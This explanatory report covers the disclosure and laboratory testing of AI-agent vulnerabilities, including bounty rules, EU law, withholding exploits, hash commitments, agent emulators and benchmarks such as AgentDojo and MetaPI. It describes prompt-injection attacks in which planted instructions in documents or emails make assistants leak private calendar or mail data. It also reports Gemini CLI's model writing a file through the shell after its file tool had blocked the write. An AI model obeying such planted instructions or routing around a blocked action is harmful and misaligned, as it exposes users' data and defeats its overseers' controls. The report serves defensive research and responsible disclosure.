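Anthropic also lets open-source maintainers decide whether to issue an advisory, and some have released fixes for its findings without one. By November, its findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, though one finding can have both.

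### Google's automatic publication rule

Google has begun to publish some reports from outside researchers. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, this policy covers reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more from the Google & Alphabet bug bounty. Google waits at least 30 days after fixing the problem and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward before publishing a report. The policy excludes special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. Researchers can suggest edits before publication and remain anonymous.

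Google made the change mainly to help researchers learn from good reports. It now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, partly because people use AI agents to write them. Public examples may help researchers and their agents write better reports.

The rule would not have made Comment and Control public, because Google's $1,337 reward was far below the threshold. A flaw that Google never considers fixed would not qualify either, whatever the reward, because the 30 days begin with the fix. A prompt-injection report could therefore stay unpublished indefinitely unless Google counts a partial mitigation as a fix. The announcement does not mention Google's separate AI bug bounty, so the rule may not cover it. The researcher who earned $15,000 there for a report in which her dental appointment was leaked might still have to publish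 it herself.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

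These reports go to a national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public. But even after a partial fix, the Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

A researcher's demonstration would not normally trigger the 24-hour report, because the rule covers attacks by malicious people on systems they have no permission to use. If Guan's own tests were the only known attacks, the vendors would not have had to report Comment and Control under this rule.

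The Act's wider duties are due to apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and will have to publish information about fixed vulnerabilities once a security update is available. They may delay publication in justified cases so that users have time to install the update. For a coding agent that customers install, this could make a silent security fix unlawful.

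The Act covers online services that a product needs to function, such as the hosted model behind an installed coding agent. A chatbot that people use only through a website will often fall outside the Act, so its users may still depend on the vendor choosing to warn them.

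## How do researchers publish a finding without the exploit?

A researcher can usually explain how serious a flaw is and how users can protect themselves without publishing the text or code that exploits it. Several 2026 studies of AI agents do this, at least until an embargo ends. But leaving out the exploit makes the result harder for others to check. It also protects users less than it once did, because AI tools can help attackers work out the missing details.

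### What a paper can still report

Without the exploit, a paper can still include:

- the class of product affected, or the product's name if users need it to protect themselves
- the threat model, including what an attacker must be able to do (such as share a document) and what the user must do
- the success rate, with the number of trials and the results of comparison runs without the attack
- the vendor's response
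- a defence, preferably with a measurement of how much it helps

Researchers need to describe the vendor's response precisely. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that they have to measure separately whether the report arrived, whether the vendor acknowledged it, whether the vendor accepted it, and whether the vendor repaired the flaw. Saying only that they notified the vendor gives readers no reason to believe the finding. The vendor's acceptance is much better evidence, because the vendor can inspect the product's internals and would often prefer that the flaw didn't exist.

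Researchers commonly withhold working inputs, code locations and full test sets. A working input, such as a planted instruction or a piece of exploit code, is usually the most dangerous because an attacker can copy it. A code location gives the file and line that contain a bug, which saves an attacker from searching for it when the source code is public. A full test set contains many variants of an attack, so an attacker who has it can keep trying after a filter blocks the first few.

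### How three papers handled disclosure

Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, reported 33 vulnerabilities in three platforms through which AI agents find services and make payments. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, studied how false reviews can change what an agent recommends. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four open-source agents that people run on their own machines. All of them informed the developers, but they made different decisions about what to release:

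| Paper | What the researchers held back | What they released or plan to release |
|---|---|---|
| Louck | Exact code locations and exploit code, until 4 October 2026 | The defence and a benchmark dataset immediately, and everything else after the embargo |
| Zendel and colleagues | The full set of attack texts, the templates behind them and the collected web pages | The defence and one example of each type of attack immediately, and the rest on request after the embargo |
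| Pirch and colleagues | All test materials, until a venue accepts the paper | Every attack test case, the testing framework and set-up instructions |

Louck notified all three development teams on 6 July and dated his preprint 27 July, with 69 days left in the 90-day embargo. The preprint names the platforms and briefly describes each vulnerability. Much of the affected code is public, so a skilled reader could start looking for the bugs without the exact locations. Louck accurately states that he reported every finding before releasing any detail, but the developers had only three weeks before the descriptions appeared.

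Louck's disclosure statement also shows why the vendor's response matters. Google's reward programme for open-source software declined his reports because of the tier it assigned them, which doesn't show whether Google considered the vulnerabilities real. Louck filed three advisories on GitHub himself. The other two teams had not yet responded, so readers of the July preprint had no confirmation from a vendor.

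Zendel and colleagues notified the provider of every model they evaluated, along with the vendors of four browser agents and two products that detect prompt injection. They included the defence in each notice and extended the 90-day embargo when a vendor was working on a fix. The attacks promoted a fictitious business, and the researchers replaced the names of real businesses with placeholders. The placeholders protect those businesses as well as users, since quoting an attack could otherwise spread an invented accusation against a real company. The web page they used to test the browser agents listed only fictitious operators and is now offline.

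Louck's plan and Zendel's differ in ways that suit what each studied. Louck's vulnerabilities are in conventional code, and once developers repair it, a published exploit is harmless to anyone who has updated. A misleading review may keep influencing agents for years, so Zendel and colleagues have a reason to restrict the full collection even after the embargo. But their attack is ordinary prose, and even one printed example of each type may teach an attacker a lot.

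### How much does an attacker learn from a partial description?

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn 898 known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. For each vulnerability, the agents received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. With standard protections switched off and two hours for each attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, or about 17%. When the researchers switched the protections back on, it succeeded again with 45 of the 157.

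In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke into the target without using the vulnerability it had been given. A description may therefore help an attacker just by showing which software is worth examining, much as a public fix appeared to attract attacks on the cohttp library within minutes.

The agents in these tests had more help than a careful paper would give, especially the triggering input. They also had the source code, which attackers would not have for a hosted assistant. But the models date from the spring of 2026 and worked without human experts. Wang and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers could turn an agent's partial exploit into a complete one.

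Withholding the text of a prompt injection is more useful when wording that works is hard to find. Suppose an attacker knows the general method, and each new wording has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. After 45 attempts, the attacker has a 90% chance of at least one success. A language model can write 45 variations in minutes, and the attacker can try them on a private test account without alerting any victim. If each wording has only a 0.1% chance, the attacker needs about 2,300 attempts for the same 90% chance, and the vendor is more likely to notice them.

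These probabilities are invented, but a researcher can estimate how hard an exploit is to find from her own failed attempts. If her first wording worked, withholding it protects users very little. If she needed weeks to find a wording that worked, she has a much stronger reason to keep it private.

### What withholding costs

Other researchers cannot repeat an experiment without its inputs. Suppose the assistant leaked the dental appointment because the researcher had accidentally left calendar sharing on. Another laboratory could find this mistake by running the same test, but people who read only a summary would probably miss it.

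Withholding details also makes it easier for a vendor to dispute a finding. The vendor, which has the full report, can say that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, and the public cannot tell who is right. GitHub gave that reply to the report on Comment and Control before paying for it. A company that sells a defence against the flaw may also have a reason to exaggerate it, and missing details would make the exaggeration harder to detect.

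Researchers can also publish the defence itself for others to test. Zendel and colleagues published theirs in full so that defenders would not have to wait for the embargo to end. Attackers can read it too and look for ways around it, but a defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it would offer little lasting protection, and publishing it lets other researchers find its weaknesses sooner.

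### The case for releasing the tests

Pirch and colleagues argue that their test cases will help defenders more than attackers. The types of attack they used were already published, and their paper recommends ways to prevent them. Anyone who builds or runs a similar agent could use the tests to look for weaknesses. The researchers told the developers of all four agents what they had found, even though the general methods were public.

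The strongest argument for releasing the tests is that developers who never received a private report could use them to check their own products, since many agents are similar to the four in the study. Developers could also rerun the tests after each update, as Cattell and colleagues recommend for reported samples.

The argument that the attacks are already known is only partly convincing. An attacker may have read about a type of attack without knowing which agents are vulnerable to it, and the paper supplies that information. The test cases would also save a less skilled attacker the work of turning a general idea into a working attack. People who install these agents themselves may keep using an old version long after the developer releases a fix.

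Waiting until the paper is accepted delays the release, but acceptance depends on reviewers and conference schedules, so it could come before the developers have fixed anything. The researchers' statement gives no embargo period and no date for when they notified the developers. Tying the release to fixes, with a deadline in case none arrive, would protect users better.

Pirch and colleagues' conclusion about benefits and risks is a judgement, as they measured neither. The conclusion is more persuasive for software that people run themselves, because many of these users can run the tests and change their settings. For a hosted assistant, only the vendor can make most of the necessary changes, and the vendor already has the report. Publishing the working input would then help attackers immediately and give most users nothing they could act on.

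### Staged release and restricted access

Researchers can release a finding in stages, as Anthropic does on its public dashboard of hashes. Anthropic publishes the hash first, then adds the finding's discovery date, status and severity ratings before it names the project. On 2 November 2026, the list had 7,349 entries, so outsiders could see how many findings Anthropic still had to explain.

A severity rating without a project name is more informative than silence, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to update. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. They described one as a memory bug in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several isolated systems on one computer. They said what an attacker might achieve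 with it and that their model had not managed to build a working exploit. They admitted that such descriptions made some of their claims difficult to verify, and promised to publish the documents behind their hashes within 135 days of reporting each vulnerability.

Restricted access lets other researchers replicate a result without making the exploit public. Zendel and colleagues plan to share their full materials with people who request them and accept research-use terms. Requests go to one author's email address, and the ethics statement does not specify who qualifies. A researcher who is known as a critic or has no university post could reasonably worry about being refused. The terms also bind only the people who accept them, so one leak could make the restriction pointless. A university or coordinator could handle requests more consistently and would still be there after the authors change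 jobs.

Another option is to share exploits only for flaws that already have a patch. *ExploitGym* includes only vulnerabilities that were already patched, and the researchers promise to withhold any new discovery until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. This rule works well for a benchmark of conventional software, but it might leave a prompt injection benchmark nearly empty.

### Replication by a third party

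A researcher can also give the full file to someone else, who repeats the test and publishes only the result. Anthropic hires six outside security firms to do this for many of its findings. By 2 November, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real bugs, including some that people had already reported and some that maintainers may decide not to fix. In the April study, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside reviewers' severity ratings exactly matched the model's for 89% of 198 findings.

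Anthropic pays these firms, so they are not fully independent, but their work is much better evidence than the model's own assessment because they reproduce each bug before confirming it. A researcher without Anthropic's budget could ask another laboratory to sign a confidentiality agreement and run the test. For a hosted assistant, that laboratory would need its own accounts and the vendor's permission, and it would have to finish before the vendor changed the service. Its result could then help settle a dispute without anyone publishing the exploit.

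### What a hash can prove

A researcher who withholds a file can publish its hash instead, as Anthropic does. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. For example, with the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

Cryptographers call this kind of promise a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message, ρ is a random value and com is the code that the researcher publishes. The commitment should be binding, so that she cannot later produce a different message that matches the code, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the message from the code.

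The random value matters because some messages are easy to guess. Suppose a researcher hashes only a product's name and a type of bug. If there are 40 likely products and 25 likely types, an attacker can hash all 1,000 combinations in less than a second and see which one matches the published hash. If she includes a long random value and keeps it secret until she reveals the file, guessing becomes impractical.

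Suppose she puts the planted instruction, the transcripts of her 20 trials and a random value into one file. On 5 March, she publishes its hash through a service such as OpenTimestamps, which links the hash to a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. In June she releases the file, and anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches, readers learn the following:

| Claim | Does the matching hash prove it? |
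|---|---|
| The file existed by 5 March | Yes, because an independent record shows the date |
| She has not changed the file since then | Yes |
| She wrote the file | No, she could have hashed someone else's work |
| The vendor permitted the test | No |
| The assistant leaked the appointment in 12 trials | No, she could have invented the transcripts |
| She ran only 20 trials | No, she could have run more and left them out |

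*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that a hash can support a claim that a file existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but does not establish authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness. If the vendor disputes the finding, the hash shows that the researcher did not rewrite her evidence after hearing the objection, but not whether the assistant leaked anything.

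A researcher could also publish hashes of several contradictory files and later reveal only the one that proved right. A complete public list makes this easier to notice. When Anthropic withdraws an entry, it leaves the hash on the list and marks it withdrawn.

Anthropic warns that the "date committed" on its list comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. An outsider who wants proof of the date would also need a saved copy of the list or a separate timestamp.

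### A summary that leaves out the exploit

With the vendor's agreement, the researcher could publish the following summary of the leaked appointment after a 90-day embargo. The product and results are invented.

> **ExampleCal Assistant can disclose appointments after reading a shared document.** An attacker can plant an instruction in a shared document that makes ExampleCal Assistant send the attacker entries from another user's calendar. The attack requires the user to ask the assistant for a summary of the document, but does not require the user's password. On 3 March, the researcher tested the web version with two accounts of her own and an invented dental appointment. The assistant sent the appointment to the attacker's account in 12 of 20 new conversations (95% confidence interval: 39% to 78%), and sent nothing in 20 conversations about a copy of the document without the instruction.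 She had tried eight other wordings, and none worked. [Omitted: all nine wordings and the position of the instruction in the document.] The vendor received her report on 5 March and reproduced the leak a week later. On 2 April, a second researcher used the full file and her own accounts, and saw nine leaks in 20 trials. [Omitted: the transcripts. A hash of the first researcher's file, with an independent timestamp from 5 March, accompanies this summary.] Since 20 April, the assistant has asked users to approve outgoing messages. It still drafted the message in 11 of 20 later trials, but sent none without approval. Users should check the recipient before approving a message, and disconnect their calendar before summarising a stranger's document.

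She left out some details for these reasons:

| Omitted detail | Reason | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The successful wording and its position | The assistant still follows the instruction, so an attacker could target users who approve messages without reading them | The vendor and the second researcher |
| The eight failed wordings | They could show attackers what the vendor's filters block | The vendor |
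| The transcripts | They quote the planted instruction | The vendor and the second researcher |

The researcher reports the number of failed wordings because 60% is the success rate of her best attempt, and readers might otherwise think any planted instruction would work that often. Attackers also learn that they may need several tries. She names the product so that its users know her advice applies to them.

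## How is a commercial AI agent emulated in a laboratory?

A researcher emulates a commercial AI agent by keeping as many of its real parts as she can and replacing the ones through which a test could affect other people. How much she can keep depends on where the product runs. Much of a coding agent is software that customers install, so she can run that software on her own machine. A hosted assistant runs on the vendor's computers, and she may see little more than its answers.

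### The parts of an agent

Pirch and colleagues use Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Suppose a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent's software (the runtime) combines the user's request with the vendor's instructions, the conversation so far, any useful memories (such as where the user lives) and a description of each available tool. It sends this text to the model, which responds with a call to the weather tool. The runtime runs the tool, adds the forecast to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This continues until the model finishes the task or the runtime reaches its step limit.

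A researcher can run some of these parts, rebuild others and only guess at the rest:

| Part | In software that customers install | In a hosted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the real one, usually over the internet | Run the real one if the vendor sells access to it, but guess at the product's settings |
| Instructions | Run the real ones, and often read them in what the software sends to the model | Guess, unless the vendor publishes them |
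| Tools | Run the real ones | Rebuild them from the documentation |
| Memory | Run the real one, which often consists of ordinary files | Rebuild the stored notes, but guess how the product selects them |
| Permission checks | Run those in the software | Rebuild visible ones, such as requests for approval, and guess at the others |
| User data | Invent it | Invent it |
| Outside services | Rebuild them as mock services | Rebuild them as mock services |

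A wrong guess about a product's instructions can change the result of a laboratory test. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model on simulated tasks, including banking. None of the reported attacks succeeded with the default instructions, but the transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. A product told to act without asking for clarification could therefore be easier to attack than a laboratory copy without that instruction.

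Researchers use four main methods, and each keeps different parts real:

| Method | What stays real | What the researcher replaces |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's client software on an isolated machine | The runtime, tools, instructions and local permission checks | User data and outside services |
| A language model that invents the tools' replies | The agent's model, if it is available | The tools and everything they connect to |
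| A rebuilt agent with mock tools | The agent's model, if it is available | The runtime, tools, data and services |
| Copied websites on a closed network | The browser, and sometimes the whole agent | The websites and the accounts on them |

### Running the vendor's own software

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests three coding agents that developers install on their own computers: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. It examines which limits the software enforces and which depend on the model behaving well.

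The researchers used a fixed version of each agent so that an update could not change it during the study. Every run began in a fresh container, an isolated space within a computer, with no route to the internet. The agents still needed a model, so the researchers set up a relay that passed the agents' requests to a hosted one. They kept the key to their account outside the container. The test files were harmless, and the researchers worked only on their own machines with their own accounts.

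In some runs, a script replaced the model and called the agent's tools directly. If the software blocks the script, it should block any model that makes the same call. In other runs, a real model decided what to do, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container, because a tool's own report could be wrong.

The scripted runs showed that Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the user's project folder, even in the mode that skips requests for approval. But Gemini CLI can also use a shell, a program that runs text commands, and in that mode it does not apply the same check to shell commands. When a real model was in control, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, and in four of them the file tool had already blocked the write. A researcher who rebuilt Gemini CLI from its documentation might have reproduced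 the file tool's check without discovering that the model could bypass it through the shell.

The same model can also behave differently in different products. Li and colleagues asked three agents, all using the model gpt-6.1-sol, to fetch a page from an internal computer. Codex CLI reached the page in five of five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five, while Claude Code never tried. The researchers thought the likely cause was the instructions and tools each product gives the model, but they did not test these separately. The difference between Codex CLI and Claude Code is hard to explain by chance, though the difference between Gemini CLI and Claude Code could easily be luck.

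Using one model for all three agents made their software easier to compare, but it meant Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran on a competitor's model. The study is therefore strong evidence about the checks in Claude Code's software, but weaker evidence about what Claude Code does with the Claude models its customers normally use.

In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how harmful instructions in online material could affect coding assistants. They tested nine combinations of assistant and code editor, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf. They ran the experiments on a locally isolated network because strangers' assistants might have found the material on the public internet and followed the instructions. Some of the assistants used GPT-4.1 or Claude 4, which are only available through a hosted service, so the isolation was probably not complete.

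Liu and colleagues used the real products, so they could count how many times a user had to click "approve" before an attack could proceed. With manual approval, attacks required one to five clicks. Eight of the nine combinations also offered automatic approval, and seven of those eight required no clicks when it was on. The researchers could not have measured this reliably with a rebuilt agent, because they would have had to guess when the product requires approval.

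### Tool replies invented by a language model

A researcher who studies a hosted assistant usually has no client software to run, so she has to rebuild most of the product. ToolEmu, an emulator from 2023, reduced this work by using a second language model in place of the tools. For example, the researcher describes an email service to the second model, including what requests look like and what the service should return. When the agent searches its inbox, the second model writes a plausible list of messages, so the researcher doesn't have to program an inbox.

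In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers find this type of emulator useful because many online services charge for business subscriptions, and a test involving several people may need several accounts. They used such an emulator to run 144 test cases covering 36 toolkits, with more than 300 tools in total.

One study tested attacks that make an agent malfunction, for example by repeating the same action. The emulated agents failed at 15.3% of their tasks without an attack, 59.4% with an attack that caused repetition, and 26.4% with one that triggered an irrelevant action.

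The researchers then built two working agents, one that used Google's real Gmail interface and one that analysed data files. The gap between the two attacks was much smaller on these agents, and for the data-file agent the irrelevant action was the more effective attack. The emulator may not have caused this difference. The researchers thought the likely reason was that they had written the irrelevant actions for the working agents by hand, whereas a language model had generated those for the emulator. Still, a researcher who finds that one attack is more effective than another in an emulator should check the result with working tools.

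Zhang and colleagues also point out that an emulator may leave out protections that real services have. A bank might require extra authorisation before a transfer, so an agent that sends money to a stranger in the emulator might fail to do so in practice. They consider the emulator better suited to studying malfunctions, which arise mainly while the model is planning what to do.

It is also difficult for a model to keep an invented inbox consistent. If it lists three messages and later returns a fourth that should have been there from the start, the experiment's conditions have changed midway.

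### Mock tools that keep track of changes

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, uses ordinary software for its mock tools. It simulates office work (email, a calendar and file storage), banking, travel bookings and the team messaging service Slack. If the agent sends an email, the mock mailbox stores it, and the agent can find it later. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo places harmful instructions where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email.

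AgentDojo stores every change, so a short program can check whether an email went out or money moved, and the researcher doesn't need a language model to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, its failure during an attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, which researchers combine with the attackers' goals. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports 629 security test cases, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports more than 900 combinations. The counts probably differ because they come from different versions of AgentDojo.

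*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises AgentDojo and four similar benchmarks for using only direct tasks and ready-made attacks. In a direct task, the agent does not have to use what a tool returns to decide what to do next. "Pay this bill" is more direct than "deal with the bills in my inbox". An agent given only direct tasks can safely ignore almost any instruction it finds in an email, but doing so would make it less useful in real work.

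Researchers introduced harder or larger environments in 2026, including *AgentDyn* (2026), *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) and the one that Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *MetaPI*:

| Environment | Released | Size | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2024 | 97 user tasks in four areas | Mock tools that store the agent's changes |
| AgentDyn | February 2026 | 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in three areas | Tasks in which the agent has to adapt its plan |
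| DTap | May 2026 | At least 50 environments in 14 areas | Copies of real services' screens and tool interfaces |
| MetaPI | November 2026 | 183 attacks on 107 tasks | Attacks added to existing tests of agents' ordinary abilities |

AgentDyn has 60 tasks covering shopping, daily life and software projects on GitHub. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), 42 of them leave the agent to work out an action or a detail for itself. AgentDyn's attacks contain no user-specific information, because attackers usually target many people at once. The agent must also read the attacker's text to complete its task. The results therefore show how often an attack works once an agent has read it, not how often agents would encounter one in ordinary use.

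MetaPI is a response to how quickly other agent tests change. Terminal-Bench, which tests whether agents can complete tasks by typing commands, went from version 2.0 to version 4.0 during 2026. Security researchers would struggle to build new environments at that speed, so Wang and colleagues reuse existing ones. They first record an agent doing an ordinary task. A language model then searches the recording for text that an outsider could have written, and proposes a harmful goal that an attacker might have. The third stage tests and revises the planted text, and the final stage repeats the task in the original environment with the best version. The researchers started with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks and obtained usable attacks for 107 of the 150.

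Wang and colleagues also give a useful rule for deciding what counts as an attack, based on what the source of a text has authority over. A job applicant may describe her own qualifications in her CV, so if the agent relies on an exaggeration, that is ordinary deception rather than a prompt injection. She has no authority to decide whom the company hires, so if her CV instructs the agent to hire her and it does, that is a prompt injection. A stranger whose email has nothing to do with the task has no authority over it, so any harmful instruction in the email counts as an attack.

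Without a defence, an agent using the DeepSeek V4 Flash model followed the attacks in 44% to 50% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Reported attack success rates against two defences, MELON and PromptArmor, were near zero on simpler benchmarks such as AgentDojo, but about 26% to 44% in MetaPI. Some of the increase may come from the more realistic environments, but Wang and colleagues also revised their attacks in up to 12 rounds, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

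### Copying websites

Some agents use a browser much as a person does, by looking at pages and clicking buttons. A mock tool that returns plain text is a poor test of such an agent, because it removes the layout, advertisements and buttons. A researcher can instead build a working copy of the website the agent would use, fill it with invented accounts and posts, and run it on a closed network. On that network, the site's usual address leads to the copy, and no other addresses work.

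DTap, for example, simulates services including LinkedIn, X, FedEx and Yahoo Finance. It reproduces both the screens that people use and the tools that agents can call through MCP. *SecPO* (2026), which uses DTap to test a defence, explains that each task has its own environment, so a message left by one task cannot affect the next. DTap also runs the agent, records what it does and judges the result.

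A closed network works for an agent whose browser runs on the researcher's machine. A browser that runs on the vendor's computers can't reach a site that exists only in the laboratory, so the researcher would have to put a page on the public internet, as Zendel and colleagues did with their list of fictitious operators, and take it down afterwards. Other people's agents could read the page while it was online, so it should contain nothing that would harm them.

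### The model is often still a live service

A laboratory copy that calls a vendor's hosted model still uses a live service. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo. The emails and bank accounts were simulated, but requests to every model went through OpenRouter, an online service. The agents that Li and colleagues tested had no internet access, but the relay still sent their requests to a hosted model.

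Testing a copy avoids putting real users, their data and third parties at risk, but the vendor still receives the prompts. The researcher can avoid this by replacing the vendor's model with a downloaded one, or with a script if she only wants to test the software around the model. Neither option shows how the vendor's model would behave.

### An experiment with a mock mailbox

Suppose a vendor sells a hosted assistant that summarises unread email and can send messages. A researcher wants to know whether a stranger's email could make the assistant reveal other messages. The vendor also sells access to the assistant's model, so she can use the real model but has to rebuild the rest.

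She starts with the threat model. The attacker can email the user but cannot log in to his account. The user asks for a summary of his unread messages and does nothing else. The assistant fails if it sends the attacker information from another of the user's emails. Under the rule in MetaPI, this is clearly an attack, because a stranger has no authority over the rest of the user's mail.

Next, she builds a mock mailbox with 12 invented messages. One is about a dental appointment and contains the code HERON-4471. The code gives access to nothing and appears nowhere else in the mailbox, so she can search for it to see where the message has gone. All the addresses end in example.com, a domain reserved for examples. The assistant has tools to list, read and send messages, with descriptions based on the vendor's documentation. The sending tool saves each message to a file and never contacts a mail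 server.

The vendor keeps the assistant's instructions secret, so she writes her own and saves a copy with her results. She also checks that the vendor's policy allows her to send these prompts to its model. Then she tests the set-up by openly asking the assistant to forward the dental message. It does so in all five attempts, which shows that the tools work and the model can do what the attacker wants.

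One version of the attacker's email contains a planted instruction. The other, the control, has ordinary text of about the same length in place of the instruction. She runs each version 40 times and restores the mailbox before every run. She alternates between the two so that any change the vendor makes to the model during the day should affect both about equally.

She also decides in advance how to score the runs. She will include a run only if the log shows that the assistant opened the attacker's email, because otherwise it had no chance to follow the instruction. She will count a run as a failure only if the file of sent messages contains a message to the attacker that includes the code. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count an attack as successful when the agent requests the harmful action with the right details, even if the action does not go through.

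The assistant opens the attacker's email in all 80 runs, with these results:

| Version of the email | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted instruction | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| Without it (control) | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |

In six of the 28 runs that did not fail, the assistant wrote the message to the attacker but asked for permission before sending it. The researcher reports these runs separately because some users would have given it. She also reads every message the assistant sent, because a simple search for the code would miss a leak that described the appointment without including the code.

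The control shows that the assistant does not routinely forward private messages when it summarises a mailbox. If the planted instruction had made no difference, the chance that all 12 failures would fall among the 40 runs with it would be about 1 in 11,000.

Li and colleagues similarly used a control when they tested whether agents would accept a false time from a tool. The agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In all 15 control runs, when the tool gave the true time, they used the correct date. Without the control runs, one possible explanation would have been that the agents were bad at working with dates.

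### How precise is a rate of 30%?

Another 40 runs would probably not produce exactly 12 failures. The Wilson interval gives a range of underlying failure rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If many researchers repeated the experiment and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

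Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of runs (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.318 ± 0.137, or about 18% to 45%. The interval's midpoint is slightly above 30% because the formula moves the estimate toward 50%, more strongly when there are few runs.

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval of about 16% to 44%, but it works badly when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. For the control, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 40 runs are enough to prove the assistant never leaks a message on its own. The Wilson interval extends to about 9%, so the control runs do not rule out an occasional leak.

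Li and colleagues used the Wilson interval to avoid overstating results from only five runs. When an agent did the same thing all five times, the lower end of the interval was 57%. They therefore reported seeing no exception in five runs and did not claim that the agent would always behave that way.

More runs would make the researcher's estimate more precise, but the precision improves slowly. She would need four times as many runs to make the interval roughly half as wide. With 48 failures in 160 runs, for example, the rate would still be 30% and the interval would be about 23% to 38%.

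Forty runs are enough to show that the instruction has an effect. They also suggest that this wording would not meet OpenAI's 50% reproducibility requirement if the live product behaved like the copy, since the whole interval is below 50%. More runs would help her tell whether a defence had reduced the rate from 30% to 20%. But they would not correct a wrong guess about the vendor's instructions, because the interval only accounts for chance variation between runs of the same copy.

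## Do laboratory results hold for the live product?

The assistant in the mock mailbox leaked the dental message in 12 of 40 runs. The vendor's live assistant might do so more often, less often or never, because it has filters, private instructions and internal systems that the researcher could not copy. Researchers who have compared laboratory tests with real products found that some attacks that work in the laboratory fail on the product, and that laboratory tests miss some attacks that work on the product.

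### Missed attacks and false alarms

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in real GitHub workflows, automated jobs that run when someone submits code. For each run, they created a temporary repository of their own, planted a harmful instruction, checked what the agent did and deleted the repository. They compared the results with those of the simulators AgentDojo, ToolEmu and InjecAgent, the last of which simulates single tool calls. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked in the real workflows.

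| Simulator | Real attacks detected (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with real workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The last column is misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the real workflows more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail.

Most of the missed attacks depended on details that the simulators lacked. For example, a real workflow can leave a login credential where the agent can read it. In a simulator without one, an agent that obeyed the planted instruction found nothing to steal, so the attack appeared to fail. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred because it did not reproduce the isolation and network limits that blocked those attacks in practice.

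AgentDojo's 71% miss rate may not hold for attacks in general, because Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included attacks that depended on the workflow's real surroundings. The rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 45% to 88%, because there were only 14 successes. The simulators were not designed to imitate GitHub workflows, and adding the missing details would narrow the gap.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 456 attacks that had worked on Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple research agent whose only tool runs text commands, and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, the task and the attack the same. Only 102 of them, or 22%, worked again. The share ranged from 9% to 36%, depending on the model and the product.

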